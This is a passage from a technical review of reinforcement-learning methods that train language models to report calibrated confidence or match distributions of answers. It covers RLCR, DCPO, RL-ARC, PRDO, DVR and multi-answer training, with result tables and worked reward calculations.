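| Before training | 39.7% / 0.53 | 53.3% / 0.40 | 56.1% / 0.39 | 47.8% / 0.45 |
| Accuracy reward | 63.0% / 0.37 | 53.9% / 0.46 | 72.9% / 0.26 | 52.5% / 0.49 |
| RLCR | 62.1% / 0.03 | 56.2% / 0.21 | 72.7% / 0.10 | 50.9% / 0.25 |

On the tasks it trained on, RLCR greatly improved calibration and reduced accuracy by less than one point. The accuracy-trained model was wrong on 37% of the HotpotQA questions, and its gap between confidence and accuracy was as large as if it had claimed 100% confidence every time. Its confidence also did no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

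Most of RLCR's advantage comes from its reward rather than its prompt, which asks the model to analyse its own uncertainty before stating a number. Adding that prompt to the accuracy-trained model only reduced its gap from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model had a gap of 0.09 even without the analysis.

A separate network can also supply the confidence. Damani and colleagues trained one to predict whether the accuracy-trained model's answers were right. The gap between its confidence and the model's accuracy was 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other tasks, not far from RLCR's results. This method doesn't change the model's answers, but it requires running two large models.

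Outside the training task, the average gap of 0.21 includes errors in both directions. On SimpleQA, the set of obscure factual questions, the RLCR model was right 12% of the time and had a gap of 0.34. On CommonsenseQA, a much easier test, it was right 91% of the time and had a gap of 0.30. If nearly all the error on each test ran in one direction, the model's average confidence was about 46% on SimpleQA and 61% on CommonsenseQA, so it was more confident on the easier test, but by much less than the difference in accuracy warranted.

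Weighting votes by stated confidence can sometimes let a correct answer win when it would lose a majority vote. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer four times, with 30% confidence each time, and the right answer twice, with 70% confidence each time. A majority vote picks the wrong answer, but adding up the confidences gives 1.2 for the wrong answer and 1.4 for the right one. Across seven datasets, Damani and colleagues found that confidence-weighted votes were more accurate than plain majority votes.

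### The cost on hard problems

Later tests found larger losses of accuracy. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with several methods. When the models stated their confidence, training with RLCR instead of an accuracy reward lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 from 40.0% to 32.8% and reduced the calibration gap from 0.515 to 0.224.

Ma and colleagues argue that the goals of accuracy and calibration conflict. They prove that when a model is overconfident and its more confident responses are more often right, a training step that raises accuracy points partly against one that improves calibration. This is compatible with the p² result, which describes the best possible model rather than how training reaches it.

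The size of the reward may matter too. The reward for a correct answer is $2c$ higher than for a wrong one, a difference of 1.8 at a confidence of 90% but only 0.6 at 30%, compared with 1 under an accuracy reward. This fits Ma and colleagues' results, in which RLCR gained 1.6 to 3.0 points on the three test sets where accuracy was above 50% and lost 4.2 and 7.2 points on the two where it was below. The evidence is weak, because those two sets have only 30 problems each. Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation would also largely remove the effect.

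Their own method, DCPO, rewards the reasoning and answer tokens for accuracy and gives the confidence tokens a separate reward. It averaged 60.8% accuracy over the five sets, compared with 56.5% for RLCR, and had a slightly smaller calibration gap (0.128 compared with 0.139).

DCPO's confidence reward is the negative distance between $c$ and a target, which isn't a proper score when the target is just 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer is right 60% of the time, claiming 100% gives an average distance of 0.40, while an honest 60% gives 0.48, so the exaggerated claim earns the higher reward. Ma and colleagues reduce this problem by mixing into the target the share of correct responses in the GRPO group, which is much closer to the true probability.

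### RL-ARC and confidence in the reasoning

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, ask the model to state its confidence $c_r$ that its reasoning is sound, in addition to its confidence $c$ in the answer. They start from the RLCR reward and subtract $\lambda_{\text{pos}}(c - c_r)^2$ if the answer is right or $\lambda_{\text{neg}}c_r^2$ if it is wrong, where the two λs set the strength of each penalty. This lowers the reward for right answers given with high confidence but low confidence in the reasoning, and for wrong answers given with high confidence in the reasoning.

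They trained three models on mathematics. Each cell again gives accuracy and the calibration gap.

| Model and test | Accuracy reward | RLCR | RL-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 56.9% / 0.40 | 54.8% / 0.22 | 56.5% / 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, other tasks | 47.6% / 0.50 | 46.0% / 0.20 | 47.3% / 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 66.6% / 0.32 | 66.0% / 0.16 | 66.1% / 0.15 |
| Qwen3-8B, other tasks | 47.2% / 0.48 | 51.0% / 0.22 | 51.6% / 0.17 |
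| Distilled Llama 8B, mathematics | 59.5% / 0.35 | 52.1% / 0.29 | 56.7% / 0.25 |
| Distilled Llama 8B, other tasks | 40.5% / 0.53 | 42.1% / 0.28 | 43.3% / 0.19 |

RL-ARC beat RLCR on both measures in every row, and it recovered more than half of the accuracy that the Llama model lost in mathematics under RLCR.

However, the extra penalties make the reward improper: the model earns more by understating its confidence than by reporting it accurately. If both λs are 1 and an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the model earns most by stating about 48% confidence in the answer and 29% in the reasoning. The most likely answer is still the best one to give. Smaller λs reduce the distortion. With both at 0.1, the model earns most by stating about 59% confidence in the same answer.

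Models are usually overconfident on unfamiliar tasks, so pushing them towards lower confidence can improve their calibration there, even though it would make a well-calibrated model worse. Lee and Lee's own tests are consistent with this. On the other tasks, penalizing only wrong answers reduced Qwen2.5-7B's gap from 0.20 to 0.15, while penalizing only right answers resulted in a gap of 0.21.

### Judges that state the share of votes

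When there are only two options, one number describes the whole distribution. A judge that gives one response a 70% chance of being preferred also gives the other response a 30% chance, so its output still includes the minority's share. Li and colleagues, whose judges learn to state this number, compared two ways of allocating 50,000 labels. They either collected one label on each of 50,000 pairs of responses and trained the judge with a Brier reward, or collected ten labels on each of 5,000 pairs and trained the judge to imitate the resulting percentages.

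They tested the judges on 1,000 further pairs with ten labels each. Error is the average squared distance between the judge's probability and the share of votes, and agreement is how often the judge favoured the majority's choice. Temperature scaling adjusts an untrained judge's probabilities with a single number fitted to labelled examples.

| Judge | Error | Agreement | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
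| Gemma-2-9B, untrained, with reasoning | 0.107 | 78.9% | 0.087 |
| Gemma-2-9B, temperature scaling | 0.084 | 80.7% | 0.083 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 5,000 pairs × 10 labels | 0.097 | 83.1% | 0.097 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 50,000 pairs × 1 label | 0.076 | 87.1% | 0.088 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, untrained, with reasoning | 0.157 | 72.4% | 0.169 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, temperature scaling | 0.117 | 74.0% | 0.153 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, 5,000 pairs × 10 labels | 0.114 | 82.6% | 0.134 |
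| Qwen-2.5-7B, 50,000 pairs × 1 label | 0.089 | 85.8% | 0.102 |

Single labels on many pairs gave the lowest error and highest agreement for both models, but for Gemma, temperature scaling gave a slightly smaller calibration gap with almost no extra work. An error of 0.076 is still large, equivalent to being off by about 28 percentage points on the share of votes. The randomness of ten votes can account for at most a third of the 0.076.

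Li and colleagues attribute the advantage of single labels to the wider variety of pairs. But the two judges were also trained differently. Imitation treats a percentage as text, so writing "0.6" instead of "0.7" can be penalized as heavily as writing "0.1". To separate the two explanations, someone would have to train with the Brier reward on the 5,000 pairs as well.

The labels came from Gemini 2.5 Flash playing personas, so the closest check against people used 1,000 other pairs, each labelled by three human annotators. The Gemma judge agreed with the annotators' majority 73.2% of the time, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4. This agreement rate measures only how often the judge picks the majority's choice, so it can't show whether three in ten people would choose an option to which the judge assigns 30%.

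### Whether the model acts on its confidence

A model can state its doubts about an answer and still give it. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told ten models that a right answer would earn 1 point, an abstention would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose points, with a penalty that varied from 0.1 to 100. The models answered almost every question at every penalty. Explicitly instructing them to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

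Wang and colleagues then had a program use each model's stated confidence to decide whether to answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, this improved every model's average score at penalties of 10 or more. GPT-5-mini's score, scaled for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. But all ten models still scored below the 0 they would have earned by always abstaining, because their confidence was too high.

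*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), however, found that four models' stated confidence helped predict when each would abstain, even after controlling for the probabilities they gave their answers.

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked models for an answer and their confidence in it, and only later let them stand by the answer or withdraw it. In four models without written reasoning, stated confidence scored 0.51 to 0.68 at separating right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Calibrated answer probabilities scored 0.62 to 0.80. Stated confidence was usually considerably better at predicting whether the model would stand by its answer than whether the answer was right.

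These findings are compatible. Confidence may help determine which answers a model withdraws first, while the confidence level below which it withdraws them hardly changes with the penalty. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Kumaran tested models trained with RLCR, which might tie stated confidence more closely to correctness. However, the RLCR reward does not depend on whether the model later answers or abstains. A developer who needs that decision to follow stated confidence can have a program make it, provided the confidence is well calibrated for the task.

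### What one number leaves out

A reader who sees "angry, 60%" can't tell how the other 40% of annotators labeled the text. They might all have chosen "sarcastic", or they might have split among several labels. RLCR gives the same average reward, 0.36, in either case, so it doesn't train the model to distinguish them. Asking the model again doesn't reveal the other labels either, because a fully trained model answers "angry" every time.

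Real models do vary their answers, but their stated confidences may be inconsistent. Damani and colleagues sampled several responses to each question and added up the average confidence in each distinct answer. If only one answer can be right, the total shouldn't exceed 100%. It stayed close to 100% on HotpotQA but often exceeded 100% on unfamiliar tasks, though by less than the accuracy-trained model's total did.

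*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) extends RLCR by asking for a fixed number of different answers in one response, each with its own confidence. The reward combines credit for including correct answers with the average squared error of the confidences. If the developer allowed two answers, an ideal response to the comment would be "angry, 60%; sarcastic, 30%". The method favors the most likely answers, so "joking" would appear only if the developer allowed a third.

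## Rewarding the distribution of answers

A model's confidence in one answer doesn't show how it divides the remaining probability among other answers. A reward can score that division too if a program can read the model's internal probabilities, compare a batch of its answers, or have it write several answers in one response.

### Scoring the probabilities after each piece of reasoning

Gao and colleagues call their method post-rationale distribution optimization (PRDO). It works on questions with a fixed list of options.

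1. The model writes four separate pieces of reasoning about a question.
2. After each one, a program gives the model's probabilities for the options a Brier score against the answer key, and the update follows the slope of that score.
3. A KL penalty keeps the reasoning close to the original model's. The reasoning earns no reward of its own.

Every PRDO update affects every option, including rare ones that a small GRPO group would usually miss, because PRDO doesn't draw answers at random. But the effect on a rare option is weak, because it shrinks as the option's probability falls.

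Gao and colleagues trained four models, with 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters, on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question. They compared PRDO with GRPO, using the same number of updates and pieces of reasoning for both, and fitted a temperature to each trained model. They measured usefulness by coverage, which is the share of questions a program accepts if it takes the model's most confident answers first and stops when 20% of the accepted answers would be wrong.

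The table gives PRDO's result minus GRPO's on 1,000 test questions. A lower Brier score is better here.

| Model | Accuracy (points) | Brier score | Coverage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | +3.6 | −0.071 | +12.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | +2.6 | −0.080 | +27.3 |
| SmolLM3-3B | +4.0 | −0.076 | +29.0 |
| Phi-4-mini | +4.1 | −0.068 | +38.2 |

For the first three models, GRPO's coverage was at most 0.5%, so its most confident answers were hardly more reliable than the rest. Before temperature fitting, 61–69% of GRPO's wrong answers had at least 99% confidence, compared with about 1% or less of PRDO's. Fitting a temperature lowers those confidences but leaves their order largely unchanged.

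Gao and colleagues chose the cut-offs for these coverage figures using the test answers, which nobody could do in practice. They therefore also chose cut-offs on separate questions, with a statistical guarantee on the error rate. PRDO produced a usable cut-off in all nine runs of the three larger models and in one of three runs of the smallest, while GRPO produced none in 12 runs.

Much of PRDO's gain in coverage over GRPO doesn't require reasoning. Gao and colleagues also trained the models to predict the answer directly, using the log score, and this produced 70% to 76% of the gain. PRDO outperformed this simpler method by 3 to 12 points.

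### What happens without the proper score

Unlike GRPO, PRDO uses a proper score and acts directly on the probabilities. To separate the effects of these two differences, Gao and colleagues trained the Qwen models with the linear score, $2p_y - 1$. The linear score acts on the same probabilities but drops the Brier score's other term, $-\sum_k p_k^2$, which penalizes concentration.

On MMLU-Pro, coverage fell from 12.7% to 0.5% for the smaller model and from 27.8% to 0.7% for the larger one, with no clear difference in accuracy. With fixed keys, the two scores have the same optimum, so the difference in coverage must come from how they handle questions the model hasn't yet learned to answer.

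The clearest test on human disagreement used ChaosNLI, in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Each time an item came up in training, the label came from one randomly chosen person. Qwen3-1.7B learned the split in human labels well when Gao and colleagues scored each piece of reasoning separately. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between its probabilities and the human frequencies was 0.067, on a scale from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap. When they scored only the average over eight pieces of reasoning, the divergence after a single piece was about 0.33.

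Fitting a temperature shrank that gap from 0.26 to 0.04, so most of it was overconfidence that a single number could correct. Gao and colleagues didn't train a version with an accuracy reward on the answers, so the experiment can't show how much of the human split such a reward would have removed.

### Where accuracy fell

PRDO did worse than GRPO at training Qwen3-0.6B to judge whether a proposed answer to a school word problem was right. The model judged 79.2% of the answers correctly after PRDO and 81.9% after GRPO. With two more runs of each method, the gap was 2.0 points, and it was 4.0 points on a second set of problems that neither method had trained on. PRDO still ranked the model's answers better by confidence. For Qwen3-1.7B, the two methods did about equally well on the original problems.

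A likely cause is that PRDO doesn't reward the reasoning and the KL penalty keeps it from changing much. Removing the penalty raised the smaller model's accuracy to 83.0%, as did 400 more steps of GRPO after PRDO. But on MMLU-Pro, the extra GRPO steps didn't improve accuracy, and they made the confidence ranking worse than continuing with PRDO did. The model gave 43% of its wrong answers with at least 99% confidence after the extra GRPO, compared with 1% after continued PRDO.

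A proper score doesn't always prevent overconfidence either. On the verification problems, PRDO left Qwen3-1.7B at least 99% confident in 92% of its wrong answers. The log score did better there, perhaps because it corrects confident mistakes more strongly. If a model gives 99% probability to the wrong one of two options, the gradient on the right option's logit is 0.99 under the log score and 0.04 under the Brier score.

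All four models are small, and most of the training used at most 256 or 320 tokens of reasoning.

### Rewarding a batch of numbers

For numerical answers, Park and colleagues reward a batch of predictions for being close to the target and for being spread out. In their example, the target is 5 and the predictions are 3, 4 and 8, so the average miss is 2. The reward for spread is half the average distance between predictions, including each one's zero distance from itself, which is 1.11. The batch therefore scores −2 + 1.11 = −0.89.

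GRPO needs a separate reward for each prediction, so Park and colleagues use each prediction's contribution to the batch's score, which is the score with that prediction minus the score without it. The table compares this reward with the negative squared error.

| Prediction | Squared-error reward | Its advantage | Batch score without the prediction | Contribution | Its advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
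| 3 | −4 | +0.20 | −1.00 | +0.11 | −1.41 |
| 4 | −1 | +1.11 | −1.25 | +0.36 | +0.71 |
| 8 | −9 | −1.31 | −1.25 | +0.36 | +0.71 |

Squared error makes 8 less likely, while the batch reward makes it more likely. The batch reward makes 3 less likely because 4 is on the same side of the target and closer. It does not favor 8 just for being unusual. In a batch of 4, 7 and 8, the 8 would contribute −0.36 because 7 is already on that side of the target.

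Park and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to predict how long programs run, how much memory they use, and three properties of molecules. Replacing the squared-error reward with the batch reward raised the rank correlation between predictions and true values from 0.60 to 0.66 for running time and from 0.92 to 0.96 for memory. It also reduced the error on the molecular properties by 1% to 8%. Each final prediction was the average of 32 samples, so overestimates and underestimates partly cancelled out.

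The spread also became more informative. With the same correction applied to every model's spread, intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time missed that rate by an average of 3 percentage points, compared with 42 with the squared-error reward and 15 after imitation training. Adding a variance bonus to the squared-error reward didn't improve predictions of running time, so variety alone doesn't explain the results.

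The model trained with the batch reward made more varied predictions than the squared-error model on all five tasks, but less varied predictions than the imitation-trained model on four. On running time, it did worse than imitation on the score it was trained to improve (a penalty of 0.339 compared with 0.307). Park and colleagues attribute this to a few extreme cases. Leaving out the worst 2% puts the batch reward ahead, but a forecaster who cares about rare values can't leave those cases out.

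One test used artificial data in which the true values often cluster around two separate peaks. It evaluated the average prediction and its ranking. These measures can't show whether the model learned to produce both peaks or only a wide spread around a single centre, which would not capture a rare second answer.

### Matching the frequencies in a survey

Social scientists who use a model to simulate survey respondents need both plausible individuals and the right overall proportions of answers. In *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) combine an accuracy reward with one for matching the frequencies of human answers, which they call DVR.

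1. The model receives a survey question and a profile of one respondent, with up to 12 details such as age, religion and political party. It answers eight times.
2. For each question, a program keeps a running estimate of how often the model gives each answer within groups such as Republicans or people over 65.
3. The program picks one of the respondent's groups at random. Each answer earns its human frequency in that group minus its model frequency.
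4. An answer earns 1 more if it matches the respondent's own, and up to 0.1 more for correct formatting.

If 10% of a group gives an answer and the model gives it 2% of the time, the answer earns +0.08 from the third step. If 60% of the group gives another answer and the model gives it 88% of the time, that answer earns −0.28. For ordered options, such as a scale from "a great deal" to "not at all", the reward instead compares cumulative frequencies, much as the ranked probability score does.

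On its own, the frequency reward pushes the model towards the human proportions. Adding the accuracy reward moves the optimum back towards the common answers. Suppose the human frequencies are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the model can't tell the respondents apart. Its rewards for A and B balance when it answers A 80% of the time and B 20%:

- A earns 0.6 for accuracy and 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 for frequency, a total of 0.4.
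- B earns 0.3 and 0.3 − 0.2 = +0.1, also 0.4.
- C earns 0.1 and 0.1 − 0 = +0.1, only 0.2.

C therefore disappears even though the frequency reward favours it. This calculation ignores the KL penalty and GRPO's division by the standard deviation. With these simplifications, C would survive only if the frequency reward had more than 2.3 times the weight of the accuracy reward, whereas Ma and colleagues weight them equally. If the model can learn from the profiles which people tend to answer C, the accuracy reward can help preserve C.

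As usual under GRPO, the model also learns nothing when all eight responses are the same, even if the group's frequencies are far from the human ones.

### Results on OpinionQA

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 169,125 answers to 174 questions from OpinionQA, a dataset of American opinion surveys. They tested it on new respondents to the same questions and on 65 new questions. Divergence is again Jensen–Shannon divergence, but with natural logarithms, so its maximum is 0.69. Group correlation measures whether the model's groups differ from the overall population in the same directions as the human groups.

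| Method | Accuracy | Divergence | Group correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Same questions** | | | |
| Overall proportions for everyone | 46.4% | 0.0071 | −0.001 |
| Untrained model | 39.9% | 0.1688 | 0.218 |
| Imitation of group proportions | 47.2% | 0.0075 | 0.077 |
| Accuracy reward | 51.6% | 0.1036 | 0.301 |
| DVR | 52.4% | 0.0679 | 0.329 |
| **New questions** | | | |
| Overall proportions for everyone | 51.3% | 0.0062 | 0.012 |
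| Untrained model | 51.5% | 0.1198 | 0.231 |
| Imitation of group proportions | 45.9% | 0.0309 | 0.062 |
| Accuracy reward | 53.5% | 0.1030 | 0.310 |
| DVR | 53.1% | 0.0879 | 0.328 |

Adding the frequency reward cut divergence by 34.5% on the same questions and 14.6% on new ones, with little change in accuracy. Divergence was lower in all three pairs of training runs. The remaining divergence is still high enough that the model could be losing rare answers, because moving all of C's 10% to A in the example above would produce a divergence of only 0.037.

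The first row in each half of the table is a baseline, not a trained model. It gives every respondent the same answer probabilities, taken from the overall human proportions. For the new questions, these proportions come from the test survey itself, so no model could have learned them. The baseline ignores demographics, yet has the lowest divergence of all.

A model that gives every group the same distribution of answers scores well because most groups answer most questions in similar proportions. Suppose 55% of women and 45% of men say yes to a question. A model that gives everyone a 50% chance of saying yes has a divergence of about 0.001. A model that gives women a 70% chance and men a 30% chance gets the direction of the difference right but exaggerates it. Its divergence is about 0.012, so it scores worse than the model that shows no difference between the sexes.

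Group correlation exposes this fault, since a method that treats everyone alike scores about zero. But it doesn't measure whether the differences between groups are the right size. The model trained to imitate group proportions scored almost the same on both measures as the method that ignores demographics, so it seems to have learned little about how groups differ.

One survey question was how much easy legal access to guns contributes to gun violence, and 52% of Democrats and 13% of Republicans answered "a great deal". The DVR model gave that answer for 51% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans. The accuracy-trained model reversed the difference, giving it for 46% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans. Ma and colleagues chose this question as an illustration, and its test set had only 33 Democrats and 31 Republicans. On the new questions, DVR lowered the group correlation for all four age groups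 in the run they examined in detail, even though divergence improved.

The experiment covers one dataset and one model, and the new questions come from the same survey panel. DVR also matches one characteristic at a time, so a model could have the right proportions for women and for Republicans but the wrong ones for Republican women.

### Asking for several answers at once

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* also tests its multi-answer method without stated confidences. The model lists three answers and earns one point for each correct one, or nothing if it repeats an answer. If the question is which countries border Germany, "France, Poland, Luxembourg" earns 3 points and "France" three times earns 0. This rewards the model for producing more than one correct answer, which an ordinary accuracy reward doesn't. But any three neighbours earn 3 points, so the model could always list the same three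 and never mention the other six.

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* trained Qwen3-8B on three tasks, including medical diagnosis, where several conditions may fit a patient's symptoms. Across 30 answers per patient, the multi-answer model named about eight different conditions and the accuracy-trained model about four, and more of the multi-answer model's conditions were correct. It also used 57% as many tokens to produce three answers, because it reasoned once instead of three times. However, its first answer was correct 42% of the time, compared with 50% for the accuracy-trained model.

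The second task used factual questions with some of the necessary passages removed. The multi-answer model's list contained the right answer 27% of the time, compared with 17% for three separate answers from the accuracy-trained model. Asking the accuracy-trained model for a list instead raised its figure to 23%, so more than half of the gain didn't need new training.

In programming, the multi-answer model wrote an average of 1.35 correct programs out of three, compared with 0.98 for the accuracy-trained model. The paper counts programs as different if their code has a different structure, which is a weak test of whether they use different methods. In the paper's example, two of the three "distinct" programs convert the numbers to text and compare the lengths. They differ only in whether they store the text first.

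Including confidences worked well for diagnosis, where the gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.01 for the first answer. It worked poorly on the factual questions, where the gap was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for a model trained to give one answer and a confidence. The multi-answer model's three confidences tended to add up to 100%, even though the right answer usually wasn't on the list.

The reward doesn't favour confidences that add up to 100%. Suppose three answers have chances of 19%, 5% and 3% of being right, and the model assigns them confidences of 50%, 30% and 20%. Giving the true chances instead would earn about 0.06 more on average. But training can reinforce lower totals only if the model sometimes produces them, and it didn't produce them often enough to break the habit.

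### The data each design needs

| Design | Data for each training question | What the reward scores |
|---|---|---|
| PRDO | One correct option, or one person's vote | Probabilities of listed options |
| Batch reward for numbers | One recorded value | Several sampled numbers |
| DVR | Many people's answers and demographic details | Running frequencies of sampled answers |
| Multi-answer training | A list of accepted answers, or a test for them | One written list |

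DVR needs by far the most data about each question. Ma and colleagues used about 1,000 training answers per question and kept a group only if at least 50 of its members had answered. This data gives DVR target proportions that stay the same however often training repeats a question. PRDO and the batch reward use single labels, which a model can memorize.

Multi-answer training needs less data about people but more data about which answers are correct. If the answer key accepts only "France" and "Poland", a model gets no reward for listing "Luxembourg", even if that is also correct. The incomplete key therefore discourages a correct answer, and asking for a longer list doesn't solve the problem.
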